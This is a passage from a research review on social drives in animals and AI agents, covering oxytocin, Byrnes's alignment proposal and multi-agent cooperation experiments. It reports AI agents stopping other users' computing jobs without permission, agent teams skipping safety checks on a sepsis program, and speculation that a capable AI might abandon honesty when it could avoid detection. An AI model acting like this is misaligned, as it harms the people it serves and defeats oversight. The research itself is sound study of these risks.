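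Hormones also affect bonding, but researchers have had to revise the best-known account of how. Prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs, bind more of the hormone oxytocin in parts of their brains than more promiscuous voles do. The Transmitter's *Mind-blowing study upends conventional wisdom on oxytocin* recounts that blocking the receptors there reduced pair bonding. But voles bred without working receptors still paired up and cared for their young. Marks (2023), in *Fresh questions about oxytocin as the 'love hormone' behind pair bonding*, describes this as strong evidence against explaining attachment by one molecule or pathway. Oxytocin still has an effect, since bonds take longer to form without the receptors, according to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*.

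The human evidence is less consistent. An early experiment found that people who inhaled oxytocin showed more trust in an investment game, but a later team failed to replicate the effect in a similar game. *How factors of the therapeutic alliance interact with oxytocin neurotransmission in psychotherapy* (2025) cites a critical review that found no robust general effect on trust. *The impact of oxytocin on emotion recognition and trust* (2024), an experiment with young women, found no effect on trust either.

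Some studies suggest that oxytocin's effect depends on whether the other person belongs to the same group. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* cites a meta-analysis in which oxytocin raised trust in in-group members but not in outsiders. *Conserved and differing functions of the endocrine system across different social systems* (2024) mentions findings of increased aggression towards out-groups, and notes that few of the human studies included women. If these findings hold up, the chemistry that helps bond a group may also make its members less friendly to outsiders.

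### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses this kind of biology to argue that human-like social drives won't appear in AI by default. He argues that the brain consists of a part that learns and an inborn part that steers the learning, and that social drives come from specific circuits in the steering part. He thinks a learner without those circuits would not acquire the drives, however intelligent it became.

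*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a learning part, made up of the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and a steering part, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part starts out more or less random and builds up a model of the world. The steering part, which genes specify in detail, supplies rewards such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. An essay in the magazine Asterisk supports this theory by pointing out that the cortex has a fairly uniform structure, as one would expect of a general-purpose learner. It also cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where evolution would have put its detailed instructions if Byrnes is right. The essayist has argued since 2016 that the brain contains many built-in training signals,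 so he is inclined to favour the theory, but he says it is far from validated in its details.

The general claim about social circuits is well supported, but its specifics have much less support. Nearly all animals have inborn behaviours towards their own species, such as mating, herding and parenting, and the mouse neurons for loneliness are in the hypothalamus, where Byrnes would expect them. It is harder to explain how an inborn circuit could respond to something a person has learned, because genes can't specify which neurons will represent a particular colleague, or that colleague's opinion of last week's talk.

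Byrnes's proposed solution works roughly as follows. Suppose Ana sees her friend Ben. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking trigger a signal in her brainstem or hypothalamus that another human is present. Her learning part gradually learns which of its own patterns predict that signal, so that merely thinking about Ben comes to trigger it. The signal then briefly draws Ana's attention away from her own bodily sensations. If her cortex represents a feeling at that moment, the steering part treats it as Ben's. Because Ana likes Ben, a further circuit rewards her when he seems happy, though the same circuit would reward her when he seemed miserable if she hated him.

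The circuit would also make Ana want Ben to like her. It is most active at moments such as eye contact, when Ben is often thinking about Ana, so she gets the most reward when he is pleased with *her*. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, calls the general version of this reward "Sympathy Reward" and the version about oneself "Approval Reward". He thinks the second leads to pride, status-seeking and a wish to follow social norms.

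He considers the division of the brain "rock-solid" and is equally confident about the detectors and the learned predictions. He feels "pretty good" about the mechanism for reading other people's feelings, but calls the specific social circuits "oversimplified at best".

The last premise rests mostly on how reinforcement learning works. Programmers can reward a system for anything they can measure, and a reward for making money gives the system no reason to care how anyone feels unless that helps it make money. People with psychopathy can be clever and competent without much compassion, which is some evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce it.

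Critics of Byrnes have argued that fewer drives are inborn than he thinks. They say that anger is inborn, but that revenge results when an angry person makes plans. Byrnes replies that people pursue revenge even when it ruins everything else they want, but he is open to the idea that one circuit underlies several social emotions. Even if only a few circuits are inborn, an AI system would lack them unless its designers included them, so the dispute matters less for AI than it might seem to.

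### Mice and artificial agents

Two studies from Weizhe Hong's group at UCLA let us compare animals that have inborn social circuits with artificial learners that have none. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) used miniature microscopes to record activity in the prefrontal cortex of pairs of freely interacting mice. They recorded 9,006 excitatory neurons in 13 pairs and 3,331 inhibitory neurons in another 14 pairs. They looked for activity patterns in one brain that rose and fell with patterns in the other.

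About 30 per cent of the variation in the inhibitory neurons followed these shared patterns, compared with about 5 per cent in the excitatory neurons. When a divider separated the mice, no significant shared patterns remained. Coordinated movement made up only 9 per cent of the variation in the mice's behaviour, so they were not simply moving in step. The shared patterns also contained information about what the partner was doing independently.

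The artificial agents lived on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. An "explorer" earned reward by reaching new tiles, and a "chaser" earned reward by colliding with the explorer. Each had its own network of 256 units, started by moving at random, and trained for 80 million steps. The researchers trained ten pairs this way and another ten without any reward for collisions. The chasers learned to pursue their partners, and shared patterns appeared in the two networks. Agents trained without collision rewards had almost no shared patterns, even when they could see their partners.

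The researchers then removed the ten strongest shared patterns from each chaser's network while it played, which is very hard to do in a living brain. The chasers collided with explorers less often and lost sight of them more, whereas removing a similar amount of unrelated activity had no significant effect. So the shared patterns in the agents helped to produce the chasing.

Hong told UCLA Health that the mechanisms driving social interaction are "remarkably similar" in brains and AI. The similarity is real, but it lies in how two systems keep track of each other, and is little evidence of bonding or goodwill. In the mice, shared neural activity was strongest during fights, and pairs that attacked more shared more of it. The AI agents' main task was a pursuit. *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions*, which tested a model on bats, suggests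 that simple positive and negative feedback could explain many findings of this kind. A missile's guidance computer and the autopilot of the aircraft dodging it would probably have shared patterns too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents don't capture every aspect of animal interaction, and these small networks were very different from language models.

A follow-up, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, involved a friendlier task. Two mice got water only if both poked their noses into a port at nearly the same time, at first within three seconds of each other and eventually within 0.75. After training, 76 per cent of pairs did better than chance, and they did worse when an opaque divider hid their partners. The mice learned to wait for each other. Artificial agents on a similar task also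 learned to wait, and removing the units that represented "hold back" made them poke too early. (This is coordination, not cooperation in Nowak's sense.)

These agents also provide a check on Byrnes's last premise. When each agent could earn its reward alone, hiding its partner made no difference to its performance, because it had learned to act without paying attention to the partner it could see. The agents that learned to coordinate did so because the researchers had written a reward formula that gave 4 points for each success and took off 0.5 for each miss and 0.1 for each step. The mice had an inborn desire for water. Both the agents and the mice learned how to coordinate, but their motivation to do so came from outside the learning process.

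### Drives and their imitation

A language model with no hypothalamus can write a moving letter to an absent friend, so the last premise of Byrnes's argument is false if it is about behaviour. But Byrnes doesn't think language models learn the way his argument describes. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he argues that their abilities come mainly from imitating human text. His premise should therefore apply only to systems that get their aims from reward. It may come to describe language models better as developers use more reinforcement learning.

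Agent A from the earlier examples, which shares a database allowance with agent B, shows what imitation leaves out. Suppose B has sent no messages for two days. An isolated mouse would have changed in that time and would seek company more eagerly as a result. If A runs on an ordinary language model, the silence does not change its weights. A may write that it has missed B if the log shows a long gap, since a person would write that. If the log has no dates, nothing in A registers how long it has waited.

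To tell a drive from its imitation, researchers can check whether the apparent drive gets stronger with deprivation and weaker with satisfaction, even when the text mentions neither. They can also test the system in new situations. A lonely animal can learn an unfamiliar route to company, while a system that only repeats what lonely people say should have trouble where human writing offers no guide. This second test isn't conclusive, because a capable model that imitates a character with a goal can also invent new ways of reaching it.

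Large sacrifices should also distinguish loyalty from imitated friendliness, provided the agent gives up something that matters to it. Human literature is full of people who give up everything for a friend, so an agent can easily write about doing the same. If developers have trained an agent heavily to finish its own tasks, and its friendliness comes only from imitation, giving another agent one spare request would not be enough evidence to call it loyal.

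 The informative case is one where helping B means that A fails its own task.

Removing the audience is a less reliable test than it seems, because human decency may also depend on having one. Byrnes was long undecided about this, and his 2026 notes present the two sides as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people stay honest partly because they can imagine getting caught. A far more capable AI could find plans with no realistic chance of getting caught, and its honesty might then collapse. The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, so pride can motivate them even when there is no chance of exposure. If A behaves well only when watched, it might be imitating people, have a human-like wish for approval, or have learned that visible misbehaviour reduces its reward.

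### Whom an artificial drive would cover

Even if developers managed to build social drives into an AI, they would still have to get it to apply them to the right beings. Human detectors for faces, voices and soft touch reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria, but many cases fall in between. Some people care about the feelings of flies and others don't. People can also learn to ignore someone whose suffering is unpleasant to think about.

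Byrnes worries that an AI might be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, or that it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He has also considered AI systems that develop social instincts in a simulation where they trade and cooperate with each other as equals, and that later train with humans around. These systems might treat humans as in-group, as out-group, or as things to which social instincts don't apply. Byrnes says he has no idea which, and thinks it is impossible to know in advance.

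The circuit he proposes for humans rewards people for the suffering of those they hate. An exact copy could therefore make an AI worse than indifferent to an out-group, by giving it a motive to hurt anyone it classed as an enemy. He would leave out the part that rewards suffering.

### What it would take to build three social traits

Loneliness is probably the easiest of these traits to build. An agent would need a quantity that rises while it is alone and falls when it has company, and training that rewards it for keeping the quantity low. A clock and a stored number would be enough to track the quantity, though language models usually have neither unless a developer adds them. Deciding what counts as company is harder. Mice need touch, which is difficult to fake, but an agent that needed messages could start a second copy of itself and have the copy send them. The agent's behaviour wouldn't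 settle whether it felt lonely.

Agents could acquire a fear of exclusion in two ways, which would look alike for a while. Developers could train them in groups that expel uncooperative members, and give expelled agents less reward. The agents would learn to avoid expulsion like any other loss, and the fear would vanish once the group had nothing more to offer. To produce something closer to the human trait, developers would have to penalise exclusion itself, even from groups that are no use to the agent. The agent would also have to recognise early signs of exclusion, such as slower replies or a meeting it didn't hear about. Language models already have plenty of material on those signs from human writing, but they lack the penalty. Researchers could try to tell the two kinds of fear apart by, for example, observing how an agent reacts to betrayal by its own group.

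Of these traits, parental care has the most requirements. Simulated agents in a study by Taylor-Davies and colleagues evolved a version of it, but a developer who wanted to build it in directly would first have to decide what counts as the child, which could be a helper program that the agent starts, a successor model or a human user. The agent would then need a lasting reason to put the child's welfare ahead of its own tasks. The voles without oxytocin receptors still cared for their pups, so that reason needn't depend on one particular chemical mechanism.

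Rewarding the agent whenever the child seems happy would be a poor substitute. Byrnes warns that an AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, and a parent agent with the same reward could keep its child sedated. Good parents sometimes make their children unhappy, for example by taking them to the dentist, because they care how the child's life goes over many years. Developers could instead train the agent to carry out a list of parental duties, which would be safer and easier to check, but the agent would not meet needs that the list left out.

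## Whether AI agents cooperate when helping is costly

Researchers can observe what an AI agent does when helping another leaves it worse off, regardless of what drives it has. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), an influential early study by Leibo and colleagues, placed pairs of agents that learned from reward alone in simple video games. In one game, the agents collected apples and could fire a beam that briefly removed the other player. They mostly left each other alone while apples were plentiful and fired more when apples were scarce. In another, two wolves hunted prey and earned more if both were nearby at the capture. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in the apple game but hunted together more in the wolf game.

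By 2024, researchers were building small societies of language models. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues gave agents a shared resource that grows back, such as fish in a lake, and most models failed to sustain it. Vallinder and Hughes had many generations of agents play a donor game, in which each agent could see its partners' past behaviour and decided how much to give them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o.

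Newer models have changed that order. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four of them write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative. Behaviour in one-off games has changed more. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, cite an early experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, nearly twice the human rate. Recent models hardly cooperate in such games when told to maximise their own score.

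### Four dilemmas and four remedies

The best evidence on this question comes from CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their four dilemmas included the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game.

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. If both name $5, each gets $5. A player who drops to $4 gets $6, so the other should drop to $3, and the same reasoning takes them both down to $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10, but if the second keeps everything,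 the investor gets 0 and the partner gets 20.

In the one-off games, GPT-4o (2024) cooperated in about half of its decisions, though it withheld its contribution in about 80 per cent of public goods games. The newer models defected almost every time, but they were instructed to maximise their own points, so these results are weak evidence of what they would do without that instruction.

The researchers then changed the rules in four ways, none of which prevented an agent from defecting. In the repetition version, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. In the reputation version, partners changed every round, but each agent could see its new partner's recent record.

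The third remedy was a mediator that could play on an agent's behalf. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both agents if both hand over the decision, and defects for an agent that hands it over alone. If one agent uses the mediator, the other gets 2 points by using it too and at most 1 by acting alone. The fourth was a contract that moved points between players. For example, a contract could make a player who defects against a cooperator give the cooperator 2 points. The defector would then end up with 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0, so cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. The agents wrote the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which one to use.

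In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
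| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four remedies can sustain full cooperation among selfish players when each player cooperates until somebody deviates and then returns to defecting. The large differences in the table must therefore come from how the models handled the rules. But the proof doesn't guarantee cooperation, because everyone defecting remains a stable outcome.

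Selection made outcomes slightly worse in the one-off games and much better in the modified games. GPT-4o died out in the one-off games because its occasional generosity lost it points. In the modified games, the models that died out were mostly those that failed to cooperate even though cooperation now earned more points. The result for repetition is the most encouraging because repetition needs nobody to enforce payments or take over decisions.

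### Why changing partners makes cooperation harder

When partners change, only strangers can punish a cheat, and they must read its record, interpret it correctly and be willing to act on it. If agent A refuses to help a known cheat, for example, A's record will contain a defection, and a stranger who sees only that may refuse to help A. Information about A's earlier partners should prevent this mistake, but the models did worse when they had it.

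In the first round of the reputation condition, before any player had a record, all the models except the Gemini ones defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. When a partner had just defected, models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time, so early defections led to more. A good record did little to stop this, as models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Their written reasoning often mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended.

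Two further results are hard to reconcile with the theory of reciprocity. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the agents saw fewer past rounds and when another round was less likely. The models may handle long histories poorly, but a lower chance of future rounds should have given the agents less reason to cooperate.

Accidental defections undermine cooperation even when partners stay the same. Zúñiga Bolívar asked models for "aggressive", "cooperative" and "neutral" strategies, then simulated populations of twelve agents in which more successful attitudes spread until one took over. When populations started with equal numbers of each, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over in 2 per cent of runs. This rose to 24 per cent when each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping to its opposite.

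### Groups of hundreds

Agents in a large group may be unable to reward or punish particular members. Willis and colleagues studied this situation with the programs that models had written from "altruistic" or "selfish" prompts. The programs played for 20 rounds in groups of up to 256, and each saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They played a public goods game, a collective-risk game in which half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game with a shared stock that grew back after each harvest. If everyone harvested as much as possible in a single round, the stock never recovered.

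In the public goods game, welfare collapsed in groups of programs written by Claude or GPT when the share of programs from altruistic prompts fell to about 40 per cent. Gemini's groups did well in this game even when every program came from a selfish prompt, because those programs cooperated fairly often. But in the shared-stock game, groups of 64 Gemini programs reached only half the possible welfare even when every program came from an altruistic prompt.

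Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who chose a model and an attitude for their assistants and tended to copy users whose assistants earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the outcome depended heavily on how many agents played together, as these percentages of the possible welfare show:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
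| Shared stock | 91% | 15% |

The arithmetic of the public goods game explains part of the collapse. The pot doubled, so an agent that contributed one unit got back 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to contain only cooperators by chance. If half the population is altruistic, about one in sixteen randomly formed groups of four contains only altruists, and these groups do well enough for others to copy them. A random group of 64 would almost never be all altruists.

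These agents couldn't talk, keep records on individuals or sign contracts, so the simulation describes what happens without the remedies that worked in CoopEval. It also assumes that users care only about how much their own assistant earns.

### Habit or adaptation

An agent that cooperates may be responding to its situation, or it may be following a habit that happens to suit that situation. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used 3,950 collective-risk games to distinguish these explanations. In each game, six players started with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of its 120-unit target, a catastrophe destroyed the units everyone had kept, with a probability the players knew.

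If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. A group that contributes nothing keeps an average of 36 units per player if the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, but only 4 if it is 90 per cent, so it should meet the target only in the second case. The two options are equally good at 50 per cent.

Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk, which could only cost them money and helped nobody. In the original experiment, which was run with people, groups reached the target in half of their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent.

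The normal prompt never stated a goal and said that the group "must" reach the target. Replacing such words with neutral ones changed little. Telling the models that only their own final payment mattered had a much larger effect, as these average contributions per player show:

| Model | No risk, normal prompt | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
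| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With a selfish goal, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing when there was no risk, but contributed the full equal share at 10 per cent risk. Extreme caution could explain this, but not why they contributed at no risk under the normal prompt. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the equal share at high risk. When the researchers asked them separately, three models could usually identify which option paid more at a given risk, but they still contributed the same amount whatever the risk.

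The models responded to other players, though often badly. Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five scripted partners and calculated its best possible play. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained most of the variation in its contributions, and the level of risk explained almost none. The models played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 the best play was to contribute an equal share, which they tended to do anyway. Qwen and Grok often kept contributing after the outcome was certain. Some of this may be bad arithmetic, since the players had to add up the pool themselves.

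A contribution strategy that works when every agent follows it can fail in a mixed group. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, with each agent contributing exactly 2 units a round. Qwen usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Claude groups contributed slightly more than necessary, which could make up for the missing units.

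Huynh and colleagues calculated which models would spread through a population. When the whole population was one group of six, Qwen did best because it contributed less than the others. In a population of 30 who met in random groups of six, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. This looks opposite to the result of Willis and colleagues, who enlarged the groups themselves, whereas Huynh and colleagues enlarged only the population. More potential partners can help cooperation even though more players in each game make it harder.

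### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Two papers from 2025, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* and *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that models trained to reason step by step cooperated less than other models. The second found that these models became free-riders in public goods games. If the effect is general, groups of agents could cooperate less as the models improve.

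In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiments, aggressive strategies became better at winning when models criticised and rewrote their own strategies. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 61 per cent as much as its cooperative ones before rewriting and 91 per cent as much afterwards. The share of simulated populations they took over rose from 2 to 23 per cent. With GPT-5.4 Mini, however, cooperative strategies took over in 70 per cent of populations after rewriting, up from 53 per cent.

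CoopEval complicates the link between reasoning and defection. Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-off games whether or not it reasoned first, and so did the small Qwen model, which has no reasoning mode. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models, which would make the two kinds harder to compare. GPT-4o was the most generous model in the one-off games, but some of its generosity looked like confusion, because it sometimes recognised the better action and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It also did worst with mediators, scoring 0.24 while both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85.

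These results suggest that better reasoning helps a model find the behaviour that the rules and its instructions reward, which is defection in a one-off game and cooperation under a good contract. If so, groups that rely on agents being generous by mistake will do worse as the agents reason better.

Differences between developers are large, but no ranking holds across games. In Zúñiga Bolívar's populations, aggressive strategies took over most often with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in up to 77 per cent of runs when aggressive agents started in the majority and moves were sometimes flipped. But Gemini models performed best in CoopEval. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with models from four Chinese companies, using one model to turn all their strategies into code so that coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. In balanced populations, aggressive strategies took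 over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Chinese and Western averages were both 5 per cent. Because the researcher requested each attitude by name, these figures measure how well each model's aggressive strategies perform, not how likely it is to use them unprompted.

### Rivalry between teams

Some researchers think that repeated meetings and competition between groups sustain human cooperation only in combination. Tonini and Galke tested this "super-additive" theory on three small language models. Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under one of three arrangements. In the first, each agent played all the others and sought the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. The third combined the two, so agents were in teams but also played their teammates.

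| Model | Repetition only | Competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most under the combined arrangement, as the theory predicts. Cogito cooperated most under competition alone, and it also did worst on the researchers' questions about the game.

The experiment supports the theory less strongly than the table suggests, because the instructions changed along with the arrangement. Agents in the combined condition were told to seek the highest group score as well as the highest personal score. Two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. An agent playing for its team's total therefore faces no dilemma with a teammate, because cooperating is the best move. Most of the extra cooperation came from games between teammates,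 which the competition-only condition did not have.

Qwen3 and Phi4 also cooperated more in the first round against an opponent whose team they didn't know. Two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so the group score gave it some reason to cooperate, and the result may not reflect generosity to strangers. Giving agents the group goal without a rival team would show whether the competition itself matters.

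### Giving up one's own work

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave models realistic jobs, rather than artificial games played for points, in which helping interfered with their own work. In one test, an agent had filled a shared computing queue with jobs that would finish just before its deadline. A second agent then arrived and could not run anything unless the first gave up some of its places. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to do so, followed by GPT-5.5, with Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro somewhat behind. Grok almost never offered comforting words in the other tests, so kind language is a poor guide to which model will make a sacrifice.

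Claude's help also depended on how distressed the other agent sounded and how much other work helping would disrupt. When it had to choose between its own task and helping another agent, Claude kept working if the other agent showed no distress or moderate distress, and nearly always helped if it sounded desperate. In a separate test, Claude monitored conversations and could step in when one agent abused another, but this left other conversations unchecked. It always stepped in if fewer than three would go unchecked, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. This pattern appeared in only three of the six conversations the researchers used. Because stepping in affected other conversations rather than Claude itself, the test measures how Claude sets priorities more than how much it would sacrifice.

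### Checking as a public good

Some help has no particular recipient. If nine agents build a program together, one of them can run all of it on real data and look for dangerous errors. Everyone benefits from the check, but only the agent that runs it spends the time, so checking is a public good.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95 per cent target meant catching at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide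 which to give up.

In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager split it among eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

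The researchers traced much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program or discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across all models. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

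The public goods comparison holds only partly, because these agents shared a goal and none of them gained by leaving the check to another. Each had instructions for one part of the program and mostly followed them. Developers often want agents to stay within their assignments, but here that left no agent responsible for the safety of the whole program.

The most reliable fix was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. The document alone didn't make agents test more, but it seemed to make them more cautious in their own parts of the work. More communication did not reliably fix the problem. Group chats helped some models a little, but having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't either.

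The results of a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, weaken the case for a single explanation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which testing, discovering and fixing problems consistently accounted for part of the gap. Having both the lead and the document still helped most models. All the models in the study came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may divide responsibility differently.

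### One agent for each user

Agents often work for different people and may have no manager. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar and group bookings.

The computing budget most resembled the shared allowance of agents A and B. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run overnight, and the budget couldn't cover all the jobs. The coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they couldn't.

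Many agents did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 per cent to 25 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a higher group score did not always mean that the agents had cooperated. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size.

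In the clinic, agents could give an urgent patient an appointment only by moving a routine one. They often offered a later date or other advice instead, even when they had all the information they needed. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day, and advice on using information and finishing the booking, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3.

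The group bookings often failed because the agent making the booking had not read a message in time, and unwillingness to help played little part. One user had a special request, such as an early meal because of medication, and that user's agent nearly always sent it to the booking agent. But the booking agent had read it before confirming in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 bookings with a rule that blocked confirmation until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent met the request, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the rule.

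Even agents that want the same outcome and have the same information can fail to coordinate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine identical agents choosing between two services, A and B, that could together complete eight jobs. All nine learned that A had just completed a job. In runs where every agent then chose A, B went unused. If each had chosen A with a probability of 0.81, they would have completed about 7.3 jobs on average. Identical agents may find it easier to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but here they needed to make different choices.

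## Whether AI agents favour their own group

The experiments on helping mostly measured how much an agent would give up, and focused less on who benefited. For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied how people favour their own groups. Several research teams have now adapted the best-known experiment from that work for AI agents.

### Groups that mean nothing

The psychologist Henri Tajfel investigated whether discrimination requires a history of conflict. In Scientific American's *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970), he reported that dividing people into groups was apparently enough to cause it. His participants were 64 Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. Tajfel told them he was grouping them by how they estimated numbers of dots or, in another version, by which of two painters they preferred. He actually assigned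 them at random, as Banyard and Grayson explain in *Experiments in intergroup discrimination (Tajfel 1970)*.

Each boy then divided points between pairs of other boys, knowing only which group they belonged to. The boys expected the points to affect everyone's pay, but none could give points to himself, according to a Lumen Learning textbook. They usually gave more to their own group, and sometimes gave it fewer points than they could have so that it stayed ahead of the other. One set of options ranged from 7 points for a boy's own group and 1 for the other, through 13 for each, to 19 for his own and 25 for the other. The last option gave his group the most points, but many boys preferred options that gave their group less and the other group even less.

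Researchers call this design the minimal group paradigm, and they disagree about why it works. In Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory, people get part of their self-esteem from their groups, so putting the group ahead makes them feel better about themselves. In some later experiments, people who had just been sorted into groups did feel better about themselves after a chance to discriminate.

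The main rival explanation is expected reciprocity. Each boy's pay depended on what the others gave him, and he may have favoured his own group because he assumed its members would look after each other. In 1993, a team that included the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested this by paying some participants a fixed amount, whatever anyone else did. These participants did not favour their own group.

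A third reason a language model might favour its group is that people do so in the text it learned from. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models (those with only pre-training) produced favourable sentences about "us" and hostile ones about "them", but only some of the models with further training did. However, completing a sentence is very different from deciding who gets something.

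### What a visible label does

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, simulated societies of 20 agents, ten labelled Kappa and ten labelled Tilon. On each turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and picked one of six actions, such as complimenting, cooperating with or criticising it. Each agent kept a trust score from 0 to 1 for every other agent, starting at 0.5. Cooperating added 0.20, for example, and criticising subtracted 0.15. Lee used six families of small open-weight models and ran 500 turns with 20 random seeds for each family and condition.

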